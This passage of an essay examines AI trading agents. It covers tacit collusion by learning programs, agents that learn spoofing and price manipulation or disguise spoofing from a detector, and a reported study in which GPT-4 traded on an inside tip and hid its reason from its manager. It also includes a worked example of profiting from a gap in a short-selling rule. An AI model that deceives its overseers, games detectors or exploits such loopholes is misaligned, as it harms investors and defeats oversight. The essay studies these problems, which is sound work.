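Both firms earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders might solve this problem with a secret agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning programs can solve it without such an agreement.

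The simulated traders used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with a score for every order size in every situation. It usually picked the order with the highest score, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the score based on the resulting profit. The programs could not communicate. Their inputs were the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period. In markets with little random trading, they ended up earning about 10% more than they would have in competition, which was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn.

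In these calm markets, the programs learned to punish each other. They did not react when the researchers pushed the price slightly away from its usual level, but after a bigger push they traded aggressively for about two periods, which cut everyone's profits. A program that bought too much would set off the same reaction, so holding back was more profitable. When the researchers hid the previous period's price, the programs could no longer detect cheating, and the extra profit disappeared.

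In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. When a large order lost money through bad luck, the program gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so the score stayed low even though the order was usually profitable. Scores that were too high because of good luck fell to a realistic level, since the program kept using those orders. Only the scores that were too low went uncorrected, so all the programs became cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

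Who loses depends on the type of market. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the researchers, Goldstein says the extra profit in calm markets comes mainly from investors who don't try to work out what an asset is worth, such as small investors who bet that recent price moves will reverse. In noisy markets it comes from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Prices become less accurate in both types of market because the programs trade less on their information about the asset's value.

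Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when there is no agreement or intent. The objection has some force for noisy markets, where traders don't punish each other. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a test for such punishment. They copied a simulated market mid-run, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively, and checked whether its rival retaliated. Q-learning traders had reduced their orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to a cartel's, but the rival did not react and the aggressive trader gained. This doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, whose theory predicts punishment only in markets with many investors who ignore information about value, because Tran and Yu's market had no such investors.

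Language models may behave differently. In the same market, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level when told to maximise its profit. Evidence from simulated shops that set prices is more mixed. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model sellers colluded more steadily after researchers tuned the sellers' instructions for profit. But Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices fell from 22% above the competitive level with two sellers to 3% above it with five, and that the effect disappeared when language models faced Q-learning programs.

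Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their main experiments involve two traders running identical software in a market that never changes, and the programs needed at least 20 million rounds before their behavior stabilized. Stock markets have many more traders and change constantly. The experiments show that traders can earn collusive profits without an agreement, but not that AI traders are doing so now.

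### Collusion without an agreement

If traders at two firms agreed to hold back, they would risk prosecution under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. But its ban on cartels applies only to agreements, and the programs never made one. Firms that only watch each other and adjust, as two petrol stations on the same street might, generally don't break this ban. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover AI agents that arrive at such an outcome by themselves.

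The law could still apply if people used software to carry out an agreement. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, argues that courts should not be troubled that a program is only a tool. Dou and colleagues raise a harder case, in which competing firms use trading systems built on similar AI models. A court might find an agreement if the firms chose a common supplier because they expected it to keep competition down, but it would have much less basis for finding one if they chose the supplier because its product was the best.

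The laws against manipulation don't fit well either, because a program that holds back buys fewer shares than it would in competition, and every order it places is genuine. Under the tort test, this looks like a loophole in competition law, because it harms the people the law protects in the way the law is meant to prevent, but without the agreement the law requires.

### Learning to break the law

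Reinforcement learning can just as easily lead to unlawful strategies, because the reward doesn't distinguish lawful profit from unlawful profit. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program to maximise profit in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. The program could place and cancel orders, and it learned that spoofing was its most profitable strategy, even though nobody had told it about spoofing.

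Byrd also tried to prevent spoofing by reducing the trader's reward according to how much its recent actions looked like spoofing. Another program scored the resemblance, after being trained on about 2.6 million short sequences of orders, some of which came from a spoofer that Byrd had written. With a score of 0.9 out of 1, a $100 profit counted as only $10. The trader learned to avoid spoofing and still made money, though less than it would have by spoofing.

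An experiment with the hand-written spoofer supports part of John Arnold's defence of spoofing. The spoofer hurt the fast traders that predict prices from the order book, and indirectly helped slower traders whom the fast ones had been exploiting. A program rewarded for other investors' welfare as well as its own profit might therefore also learn to spoof, at least in a market like the one in the experiment.

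A learning trader can also find ways to manipulate prices without fake orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) required a program to start and finish with no shares in a simulated market. Except for the effect of the program's own trades, prices were equally likely to rise or fall, so any expected profit had to come from moving the price. The program found profitable strategies when prices were moderately volatile, but not when they were so volatile that it couldn't detect its effect on them. Every trade was real, but none would have been worthwhile without that effect, so the program would fail the test from *Masri*.

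*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes another group's experiment, in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise it as ordinary market making. When the researchers trained a detector against it, the model eventually had to make markets honestly to avoid being caught. Like Byrd's remedy, this worked because the researchers knew what spoofing looks like and could give the detector examples, which nobody could do for a loophole that is still undiscovered.

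Language models can also break a rule they have been told about. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 acted as a trader at a simulated firm that needed better results. When it received an inside tip about a merger, it often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. The pressure came from the situation the researchers described, not from training the model to maximise profit. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how often current models would do this.

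### AI agents that trade for customers

AI agents already trade with real customers' money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) says Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. It also lists smaller services that let AI agents manage real money, such as Composer and RockAlpha. The number of accounts doesn't show how much the agents trade or how closely their owners supervise them.

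Officials have worried more about crashes than about predatory trading. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents that might all trade the same way at once. The Bank of England warned around the same time that such agents could trigger a market meltdown. Experiments by Wang and Saxena give some support to this concern. When they showed three recent language models a fake news headline, each model sold its entire holding. In a simulated market, 400 agents that behaved like this caused a crash every time.

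Agents that react so predictably may be victims of predatory trading more often than they profit from it. A trading firm that can predict how a popular agent will respond to a headline can buy or sell first. A fast firm would not need to see the agents' orders, because it could run the same model itself.

### What a retail agent could do

A retail customer's agent can't realistically take part in latency arbitrage. The most common winning margin in the London races was 5 to 10 microseconds, while a language model usually takes a second or more to answer. The agent's orders also have to pass through a broker and often a wholesaler. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes speed as a scarce resource that firms compete for, and a customer with an app doesn't have access to it. An agent working for a firm that already owns the hardware could still design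 the strategy and write the code, while a much faster program sends the orders.

Order anticipation is more feasible, because a large order may take all day and leaves traces in public data. Suppose 100 customers' agents detect the pension fund's order for 200,000 shares, and each buys 200 shares at $50.00. Together they buy 20,000 shares, as many as the trading firm bought in the earlier example. If their purchases move the market in the same way and they sell to the fund at $50.05, each makes $10 and the fund pays $4,000 more. The agents would not need to coordinate, since copies of the same model given the same data may well reach the same conclusion. Specialist firms would probably spot the fund first and leave little profit for slower agents.

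Payment for order flow goes to brokers, so a customer's own agent can't collect it, and could even protect the customer by comparing the prices that different brokers get. The risk comes from agents that work for the broker. In the earlier example, wholesaler A pays the broker 20 cents, while wholesaler B pays nothing but saves the customer 50 cents. An agent rewarded for the broker's revenue would choose A.

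If the broker also required the agent to pass its quarterly reviews of execution quality, the agent would be in much the same position as the model in Liu's study. It could learn how much worse a customer's price can be before a review counts the difference as material, and take as much in payments as it can within that limit. The agent would need only records of past orders and the ability to choose where to send the next one, not special hardware.

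## The argument that obeying the law is enough

An agent that snipes stale quotes all day breaks no rule, and neither does one that spots a pension fund's order in public data and buys ahead of it. Someone who thinks these agents behave exactly as they should could give five reasons:

1. Laws that elected legislatures pass are a more legitimate constraint on an AI agent than values that a technology company picks.
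2. Law has recognised sources, and courts that settle disputes about what it means. Ethics has neither.
3. People are free to do whatever the law does not forbid, and they need fair notice of what it forbids.
4. A trading agent owes loyalty to its principal, and it harms the principal by turning down lawful profit.
5. If one agent turns down a trade, a rival takes it, and the slower investor is no better off.

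The strength of these reasons depends on what obeying the law is supposed to be enough for. It might be enough for the agent's conduct to be permitted, meaning that nobody should punish the agent or its owner. It might be enough for the agent to be well aligned, meaning that it has done all that people should want of it. Or it might be enough as a starting point, to which developers should add other limits where they need them. A firm defending a lawsuit only has to show that its trades were permitted, but a developer choosing an alignment target has to consider all three senses.

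### Legitimacy

*Law-Following AI* supports its claim about legitimacy with a dispute from early 2024. Google had adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people. The system drew German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, and it refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. Critics concluded that Google's staff had built their own politics into the product. An American statute, by contrast, must pass two chambers that different electorates choose, and courts can strike it down. If developers hold their agents only to the law, customers can also give those agents a wider variety of values.

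The same worry applies to trading. Suppose one company's model runs agents for 150,000 investors, and the company makes the model refuse to trade ahead of large orders. The company would have set a trading rule for all of them, without a vote or a hearing, on a question the SEC raised in 2010 and left open.

But most trading rules are not statutes. Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act, but the SEC's appointed commissioners wrote the trade-through rule. FINRA, the industry's own regulatory body, writes the rules on best execution and front-running, subject to the SEC's approval. The point about two elected chambers applies only indirectly to these rules. Their claim to legitimacy is instead that the public can comment on proposals and courts can review the results. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in designing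 AI systems, lists public comment among the features that make lawmaking accountable.

The people with the most at stake are likely to comment the most on proposed rules. In the London data, a typical firm among the top six won about £3.5 million a year from races, while an investor lost about 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. The firm can afford lawyers to oppose a new rule, and the investor has little reason to write a letter. This is a reason to defer less to a rule that suits the industry than to a statute passed after open debate, though it doesn't prove that lobbying decided any particular rule.

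The absence of a rule has even less democratic authority. The SEC proposed auctions for retail orders in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025 under different commissioners. Brokers can still send orders straight to wholesalers, but Congress never voted to protect their freedom to do so. If an agent invents a new strategy, no public body will have considered it.

Kolt and colleagues also describe what scholars call legal endogeneity, in which the people a law is meant to restrain end up controlling it. They worry that AI systems could do this by helping to write the rules that govern them. A trading firm could have one agent draft letters opposing a rule while another makes the trades the rule would have stopped.

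A defender can reply that a flawed public process is still better than a company's private choice, since people can challenge a regulator in court or vote for a government that will appoint a new one. That is a good reply when a developer wants to impose limits on customers who don't want them, but it doesn't apply when the principal chooses limits that bind only its own agent, as when a pension fund tells its agent not to trade ahead of other pension funds.

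The law's legitimacy is therefore a good reason to build on it, and a reason for developers to be slow to forbid lawful trades. It does not show that a well-aligned agent would make every lawful trade. *Law-Following AI* calls law the most legitimate single source of values in a republic, which allows for other sources.

### Sources and courts

An agent's compliance with the law is easier to test than its values, because an engineer can look up the statutes, rules and decided cases. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI companies' guidance on how a model should apply a principle such as "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. Courts have worked through far more disputes, and each ruling helps to settle later ones. No institution has the authority to decide whether sniping is unfair in the way a court can decide whether it is illegal.

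Trading law is a hard test for this claim. The pension funds that sued the exchanges over faster access filed in 2014 and lost in 2022, while traders raced each other in a typical large London stock about once a minute. Federal courts also disagree about when a real trade made for a bad reason counts as manipulation, so an agent often has to decide whether to trade without a clear precedent.

*Law-Following AI* considers having the agent predict what a court would decide. US federal courts do something similar when they apply state law on a point that the state's highest court has not settled. The agent would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as hiding evidence or bribing a judge. The method works poorly for rules that rarely reach a court, and many disputes between brokers and FINRA end in a settlement.

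The paper's tolerance for some legal risk becomes a problem when an agent has many strategies. Suppose the agent uses any strategy it thinks has at most a 5% chance of being illegal. With two unrelated strategies, each at that limit, the chance that at least one is illegal is about 10%. With 20, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tolerance that seems cautious for one human trader could therefore make lawbreaking likely for an agent that keeps finding new ways to trade. A developer would need to limit the agent's total legal risk as well as the risk of each strategy.

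Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *Legal Analogues for AI Actorship and technical feasibility of Law Alignment*, questions whether law is a more legitimate and workable target than values. The paper accepts that the legal side of the proposal would be easy to put in place, but argues that current alignment research undermines the proposal. *Law-Following AI* itself grants that nobody can yet make an AI system reliably obey any chosen set of constraints. Clear legal sources don't make an agent obey, although they help developers notice when it has failed.

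Engineers can look up a legal standard and courts can clarify it, which makes it much easier to build on than a standard that exists only in a company's document. But a court can find a trade lawful without deciding whether a good agent would make it. Judge Clarke made the same distinction when she acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers and declined to decide whether their conduct was moral.

### The liberty to do what the law permits

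The best-known statement of this liberty comes from a British tax case. The Duke of Westminster had signed deeds promising regular payments to his gardener and other staff, who went on working for him. He could deduct these payments, but not wages, from the income on which he owed surtax, an extra tax on the rich. The tax authorities argued that the payments were wages in substance. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the duke in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster* in 1935. Lord Tomlin held that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax, even if his fellow taxpayers do not appreciate his ingenuity. British courts have since narrowed the ruling.

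Fair notice makes the liberty useful, because people can plan only if they know beforehand what the law forbids. US courts will not enforce a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. If the SEC could fine a firm for last year's latency arbitrage because it now considers the practice unfair, no trader could be sure that today's trades would not be punished later.

An American case from the same year shows where the liberty ends. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business. If her company had simply handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she took three steps:

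1. She set up a new company.
2. Her old company transferred the 1,000 shares to the new one, which issued all its own stock to her.
3. Within days she dissolved the new company, received the 1,000 shares and sold them at a profit.

The tax code exempted transfers between companies that were part of a "reorganization", and her steps fitted the code's definition. She therefore reported a capital gain, which was taxed less.

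The Second Circuit, in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), agreed that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low and have no duty, even a patriotic one, to pay more. The Supreme Court also accepted this freedom in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). But both courts ruled against Gregory, because the new company used in her tax scheme had done no other business and was never meant to. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* summarises the decision as finding that the scheme met the statute's technical requirements but was not a reorganization as the statute intended.

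*Gregory* therefore undercuts the idea that an agent is safe once its conduct fits the wording of a rule. The liberty covers what the law permits, which the wording alone may not settle. The Supreme Court set aside Gregory's wish to save tax and looked at what she had done. The judge in *Masri* later took a similar approach to trading.

Sniping passes this kind of scrutiny. The firm that bought the pension fund's shares made a real purchase for an ordinary reason, and it claimed no exemption that Congress had meant for someone else. *Gregory* limits the liberty, but latency arbitrage still falls within it, so an agent's owner has a strong case that the trade was permitted.

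This liberty means only that the trader has no legal duty to refrain from a trade, which is not a reason to make it. *Law-Following AI* accepts that many immoral actions are legal, and that often they should be. The comparison with tax also leaves out who loses the money. The duke saved money at the expense of the Treasury, and the government could ask Parliament to change the law. A sniper profits at the expense of other investors, who can't change the rules themselves.

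Fair notice is an argument against punishing people without warning, and declining a trade is not a punishment. But fair notice is also an argument against hidden limits, so a customer who pays for a trading agent should know beforehand which lawful trades it will refuse.

### Loyalty to the principal

Suppose a small pension fund's agent could make $9 for the fund's members by taking a stale offer, but leaves it alone out of consideration for the seller. The members did not hire the agent to be generous with their savings. Under the law of agency, an agent must act for its principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that this duty spares the principal from listing everything the agent may and may not do.

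The duty has a legal limit, since an agent only has to obey lawful instructions. People who think obeying the law is enough treat this as the only limit, so they think the agent should pursue its principal's interests by any lawful means.

But a loyal agent does what its principal wants, which may not be to make as much money as possible. Riedl and Desai describe implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands it needs to do to carry out its task. An assistant told to send a document overnight can choose the courier. An agent told to earn good returns for a charity could reasonably doubt that the charity wants it to push the price down by selling alongside a distressed fund, and it could ask.

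A trading firm has usually made its wishes clear. If it wants every lawful profit, an agent that secretly holds back is disloyal. But an agent can decline some lawful trades without being disloyal if the firm knew about its limits beforehand, just as an employee who says at the job interview that they won't do certain work does not betray an employer who hires them anyway.

Lawyers are a useful comparison because, as Kolt and colleagues note, they routinely exploit loopholes for their clients. Most people accept this as part of the job. But a lawyer in court faces another lawyer and a judge, and professional rules forbid frivolous or abusive claims even if the client wants to make them. A slower investor has no comparable protection at the moment of the trade.

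One response is to widen the agent's loyalty. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a suggestion that AI systems might owe duties to a broad set of people, perhaps including the general public, and balance those duties. This is hard to apply to a trade in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an agent owed the buyer and the seller equal loyalty, it would have no reason to prefer a price of $20.02 to one of $20.11. A workable version would have to let the agent favour its principal while giving some weight to everyone else's interests.

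The duty of loyalty counts against payment for order flow. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company running the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. A broker's agent does much the same if it picks wholesaler A because of the payment. The agent may be loyal to the broker, but the broker owes its own duty to the customer and can't escape it by using software.

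Loyalty is part of being well aligned, but it concerns only how an agent treats its principal. An AI henchman is loyal too, so loyalty can't show that the law protects other people well enough.

### If one agent abstains

Latency arbitrage best illustrates the claim that abstaining achieves nothing. In the earlier race between a market maker and four equally fast snipers, investors paid $30 for each price jump. If one sniper's owner decides sniping is unfair and drops out, the market maker loses three races in four instead of four in five, so its average loss falls from $24 to $22.50.

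Investors gain nothing from this. The market maker now keeps $7.50 per jump, and each remaining sniper also averages $7.50, so the spread stays at two cents for the same reason as before. The $6 the abstainer gave up goes to its four rivals, $1.50 each.

| Snipers left | Market maker keeps, per jump | Each sniper averages, per jump | Investors pay, per jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $30 |
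| 3 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $30 |
| 1 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $30 |
| 0 | $0 | – | $0 |

Investors save nothing until the last sniper leaves. In the table, they then save the full cost because this version of the model leaves out private information and the market maker's other costs. The narrow winning margins in the London data suggest that another sniper is usually ready to replace one that leaves.

A rule that bound every firm would end sniping, which no firm can do by abstaining alone. Batch auctions would do this by changing how the exchange works. A ban on sniping might too, if regulators could define it. Under such a ban, law-following agents would stop sniping even where enforcement was weak. Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage of using law as the target for AI agents that the target changes whenever lawmakers change the rules. Firms that snipe only because a rival would otherwise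 take the trade have no reason to oppose such a rule in principle, though they might object to its details.

The replacement argument is a seriously flawed defence of lawful conduct because it applies just as well to crime. If several firms are spoofing the same stock, one more spoofer may make little difference, but a law-following agent must still refuse. Anyone who uses the argument to defend sniping but not spoofing must be relying on something else, such as the liberty to do what the law permits.

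Whether restraint helps investors also depends on the practice. When a broker chooses wholesaler B, no rival is waiting to cheat the customer, who saves 50 cents. If an agent discovers a new way to exploit slower investors and doesn't use it, those investors may keep their money until someone else finds the same method.

Order anticipation falls in between. In the earlier example, 100 customers' agents together cost a pension fund $4,000. If one agent had abstained and nobody had taken its place, the fund would have saved about $40 and the agent's owner would have given up $10. If a specialist firm had taken the agent's place, the fund would have saved nothing.

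When all 100 agents run on the same model, though, its developer can make them all abstain at once. The developer of a popular model therefore often can't argue, as an individual customer can, that abstaining would make no difference. *Law-Following AI* notes that AI developers are also easier to regulate in advance than individual users, because there are fewer of them and they can better absorb the cost.

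If another trader is certain to make the trade when the agent abstains, as is nearly the case in a latency race, a well-aligned agent might reasonably make it. But its reason would be that abstaining helps nobody, not that the trade is legal.

### Law as a lower bound

Someone could try to combine these reasons into a stronger argument: the agent owes its principal every benefit it can legitimately provide, the law is the only legitimate limit on that duty, and the law allows sniping, so a well-aligned agent snipes. The conclusion follows if the law is the only legitimate limit. But principals can choose their own limits, customers can agree to limits in a contract, and an exchange such as IEX can set conditions for everyone who trades there. None of these limits involves a technology company imposing its values on an unwilling customer.

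Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, call legal alignment a "critical lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, and describe it as "necessary, but not sufficient". This is partly because law covers only a small part of what a community values. Lawmakers also tend to react to new technology rather than anticipate it, and they wrote most existing laws with people in mind. Some conduct that is harmless when a person does it could be harmful when AI systems do it much faster or on a much larger scale. For example, thousands of agents guessing that a fund is buying could cost it a great deal, even though one trader making the same guess costs it little.

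If the law is something to build on, it sets a lower bound on the agent's conduct. A developer would have to make the agent refuse spoofing and insider trading whatever else it does, but whether it should also refuse some lawful trades would remain an open question.

Even as a minimum standard, obeying the law has exceptions. Kolt and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit might fail someone in a medical emergency, and they say a well-aligned system would refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide. Trading agents will rarely face emergencies or laws like these. A trading agent that never manipulates prices gives up some profit for its principal, but it is hard to think of a case where manipulation would benefit anyone else.

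## The argument that the purpose of the law should bind as well

An agent that obeys the law will not spoof, but it may use any gap that the rules happen to leave. The main argument for asking more of it concerns what capable AI agents do to the rules themselves:

1. People who write rules expect the people who follow them to have limited time, skill and nerve.
2. A capable agent that looks for profit within the rules will find gaps faster than lawmakers close them.
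3. The same text therefore protects investors less than it did when only people were looking for gaps.
4. To keep the protection where it was, agents have to respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

Someone can accept this argument and still think people were always free to do what the law did not forbid. On this view, society could tolerate that freedom because few people could make much use of it.

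### Which steps rest on evidence

Lawmakers seem to count on human limits. Kolt and colleagues observe that most laws presuppose human capacities and that their drafters expected only partial enforcement. A trader who thinks of a way around a rule has to pay a lawyer to check it, and may drop the idea for fear of bad press. An agent rewarded only for profit can check thousands of such ideas cheaply, and fear of bad press won't stop it from using them.

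There is also some evidence that AI systems are good at finding gaps. The model in Liu's experiment rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) reports a much lower figure on a harder test, in which lawyers planted a serious flaw in existing legislation, for instance by narrowing a definition so that conduct everyone expected to be illegal became legal. The best of six leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10%, with a margin of error larger than the score. That result is now old. By October 2026 the top model scored 88.56% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, though a model could do well on those without being good at spotting a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

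Closing a gap can take a long time. Sadler and Sherburn's main example is a clause in Australia's constitution that has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that the clause, combined with other countries' citizenship laws, disqualified several sitting politicians, including the deputy prime minister. Resolving the consequences took about 18 months.

If traders find *g* gaps a year and regulators take *T* years to close each one, about *g* × *T* known gaps are open at any time. At two gaps a year and 18 months to close each, about three are open. If agents find 20 a year, the number rises to 30, and regulators would have to close each gap within about eight weeks to bring it back to three. The simulated regulator in Liu's experiment patched its rules after every round, but few real regulators could work that fast.

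The text of the law may still protect investors just as well overall, because law-following agents also break fewer rules than people do. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues mention research on what would happen if software monitored compliance with European data protection law across the internet. Rules that authorities rarely enforce could then have a stronger effect than legislators intended. Replacing human traders with law-following agents might similarly reduce petty violations while increasing the use of loopholes, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

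The last step is mostly a judgement that the old level of protection was about right, and that restraint by agents preserves it better than the alternatives would. Lawmakers could instead repair rules faster or rely more on open-ended standards such as FINRA's "just and equitable principles of trade". Those remedies would also bind traders who don't use AI. But they take time, and until then investors depend on agents choosing not to make trades that are lawful but predatory.

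### Text or purpose

Proponents of law-following AI are aware of the problem. *Law-Following AI* lists how to find and fix loopholes quickly among its open questions. Its authors worry that an agent barred from illegal methods has a strong incentive to find legal ones, including methods that exploit gaps lawmakers would want to close if they knew about them. The workshop's question of whether such an agent should be "a textualist or a purposivist" is partly about what the agent should do when it finds such a gap.

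Rule 105, the SEC's restriction on short selling before a share offering, shows the difference between a law's wording and its purpose. Without the rule, short sellers could push the market price down before a company prices its new shares, then buy the new shares cheaply. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20.00, and it will sell new ones next week at 5% below the market price. An agent pays a dealer 70 cents a share for options to sell 100,000 shares at $20.00. To limit its risk, the dealer sells shares short, which pushes the market price to $19.80. The company now gets $18.81 for each new share instead of $19.00. The agent buys 100,000 of them, uses its options to sell them at $20.00, and makes $49,000 after the cost of the options.

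A textualist agent would note that the rule restricts people who sell short and then buy in the offering, and that the agent itself has sold nothing short. A purposivist agent would see that the company lost 19 cents a share in the way the rule is meant to prevent, and would decline the trade. The SEC might still challenge such a trade as a sham, but the agent has to decide before the SEC has looked at it.

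Textualists have a good reply. The wording of a rule is what lawmakers or regulators managed to agree on, and they may have limited its reach deliberately. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". If the SEC had considered options and decided to leave them out, an agent that declined the trade would be enforcing a rule the SEC had chosen not to make. The reply is much weaker when nobody thought of the strategy, which is the situation the argument about fast discovery concerns.

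If a developer never decides whether an agent should follow the law's purpose as well as its letter, the agent will presumably act on whatever leaning it picked up in training. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes this choice in a set of questions for language models.

### The bad man and the internal point of view

An agent can also read a rule dishonestly. *Law-Following AI* notes that it is difficult to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation or just making an excuse. An agent rewarded for profit has a reason to describe the purpose of every rule so narrowly that its own trade doesn't conflict with it.

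Holmes's "bad man" and Hart's "internal point of view" describe two attitudes an agent might bring to this task. Hart used a traffic light to explain the difference. An observer who watches a junction for long enough can predict that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. For the drivers, red is a reason to stop, and they criticise drivers who don't. The bad man is like the observer, except that he predicts what courts will do to him.

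Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, applies this contrast to AI agents. If they resemble the bad man, society needs penalties that work on them, such as confiscating their assets or shutting them down. Kolt doubts society can rely on such penalties. Developers may not want to build agents that could lose them money this way, a very capable agent may be hard to shut down, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. An agent with the internal point of view would follow the law without being threatened. Kolt adds that it might also respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter.

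To show why this matters, Kolt quotes the computer security researcher Bruce Schneier, who in 2021 imagined giving an AI the world's financial information and all its laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier guessed that it would come up with many new tricks, including some that people would never notice because they were beyond human understanding. Kolt thinks penalties would surely fail here. Fines for illegal trades, however large, do not apply to legal ones.

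But the internal point of view doesn't solve Schneier's problem by itself. A conscientious taxpayer can accept tax law as a genuine guide to conduct and still claim every deduction it allows. Likewise, an agent could refuse to break any rule, even unobserved, and still make the $49,000 from the share offering, because it treats only the rule's wording as binding. To turn down that trade, it would have to accept the rule's purpose as a guide too. Kolt concedes that even the internal point of view is hard to build or test for, since agents often learn to score well on a measurement without having the quality it is supposed to measure.

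### Profiting from market failures

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, offers a moral argument for restraint that doesn't depend on how anyone reads a statute. He asks why societies let firms pursue profit at all. In *The Corporation's Place in Society*, a review of Heath's book, Rauterberg (2016) explains that the law sends managers to prison for agreeing on prices with their rivals, even though people admire cooperation in most of life. The law does this because competition between firms benefits everyone else. Heath therefore sees the market as a staged contest meant to produce efficiency, a state in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

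Profit benefits society when a firm earns it by making something better or cheaper, but not when it comes from a market failure, such as when a factory's pollution harms its neighbours or a seller hides a defect from buyers. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath argues that profiting from such failures is wrong because "it undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation". In his view, managers may compete hard, but only with strategies that would be permissible under perfect competition. Where the written rules don't enforce this limit, managers "should respect the spirit of these rules".

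Latency arbitrage does badly by this standard because firms waste money on beating each other by microseconds, and because it widens spreads, which discourages trades that would have benefited both sides. In a perfectly competitive market everyone would get the news at the same time, so firms would have no reason to race. The pension fund's $9 loss does not by itself make the market less efficient, since the sniper gained what the fund lost.

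Heath's standard is too strict if applied literally to order anticipation. No single order moves the price under perfect competition, so every form of anticipation would be wrong. The pension fund's attempt to hide its order would also be wrong, because it works only if other traders know less than the fund does. A better test is whether a strategy makes the market work worse. Selling alongside a distressed fund has that effect, but taking the other side of the oil fund's announced trades does not. Buying ahead of a well-informed investor corrects the price sooner but reduces the reward for research, so its overall effect is unclear.

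With payment for order flow, the relevant market failure is that customers don't know what price another broker would have gotten them. Robinhood's deal with its wholesalers exploited that ignorance, which Heath's view plainly forbids. A broker that takes payments but still gets excellent prices doesn't exploit it. Any effect on the public spread matters less here, because in the earlier example it only moved costs between investors.

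Rauterberg finds Heath's view attractive but utopian. If ExxonMobil's managers decided to cover the full cost of the carbon in its products, at an estimated $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, shareholders would replace them. Even if the shareholders agreed, the share price would fall, and someone could buy the company cheaply and reverse the policy. Heath suggests that managers in an industry might learn to trust each other enough to hold back together. Rauterberg answers that such agreements would break down as cartels do, and would attract less scrupulous newcomers. This objection to relying on conscience applies strongly to a latency race. But it doesn't settle what firms ought to do, and it has less force against a limit that the developer of a widely used model builds into every copy.

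Other critics dispute the scope of the duty. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* argues that the duty can't bind only managers, because markets would still be inefficient if everyone else exploited market failures. If so, the duty also binds a retail customer whose agent notices a pension fund's order. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that when firms do harm by seeking special advantages from public rules, the failure is the government's, not the market's. That argument is relevant to sniping because, going by the SEC's account of the trade-through rule, a government rule may have created some of the stale quotes.

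Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, raises a deeper doubt about using an ideal market to guide conduct in a real one. Under a related economic result, the theory of the second best, removing one imperfection from a market can make it worse if others remain. Canada's message fees, for instance, helped some large investors but widened spreads. An agent therefore can't assume that a trade is harmful just because it would be impossible under perfect competition. It needs evidence about the actual market, which exists for latency arbitrage but not for a strategy the agent has just invented.

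Heath also leaves out equality. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022) discusses Abraham Singer's complaint that Heath's theory gives managers no egalitarian duties. Heath's argument concerns only efficiency, so it doesn't capture the objection that a rich trading firm took $9 from pensioners. His view is best used as a reason to look hard at profits that come from market failures, and it doesn't cover everything an agent owes to other people.

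### Vehicles in the park

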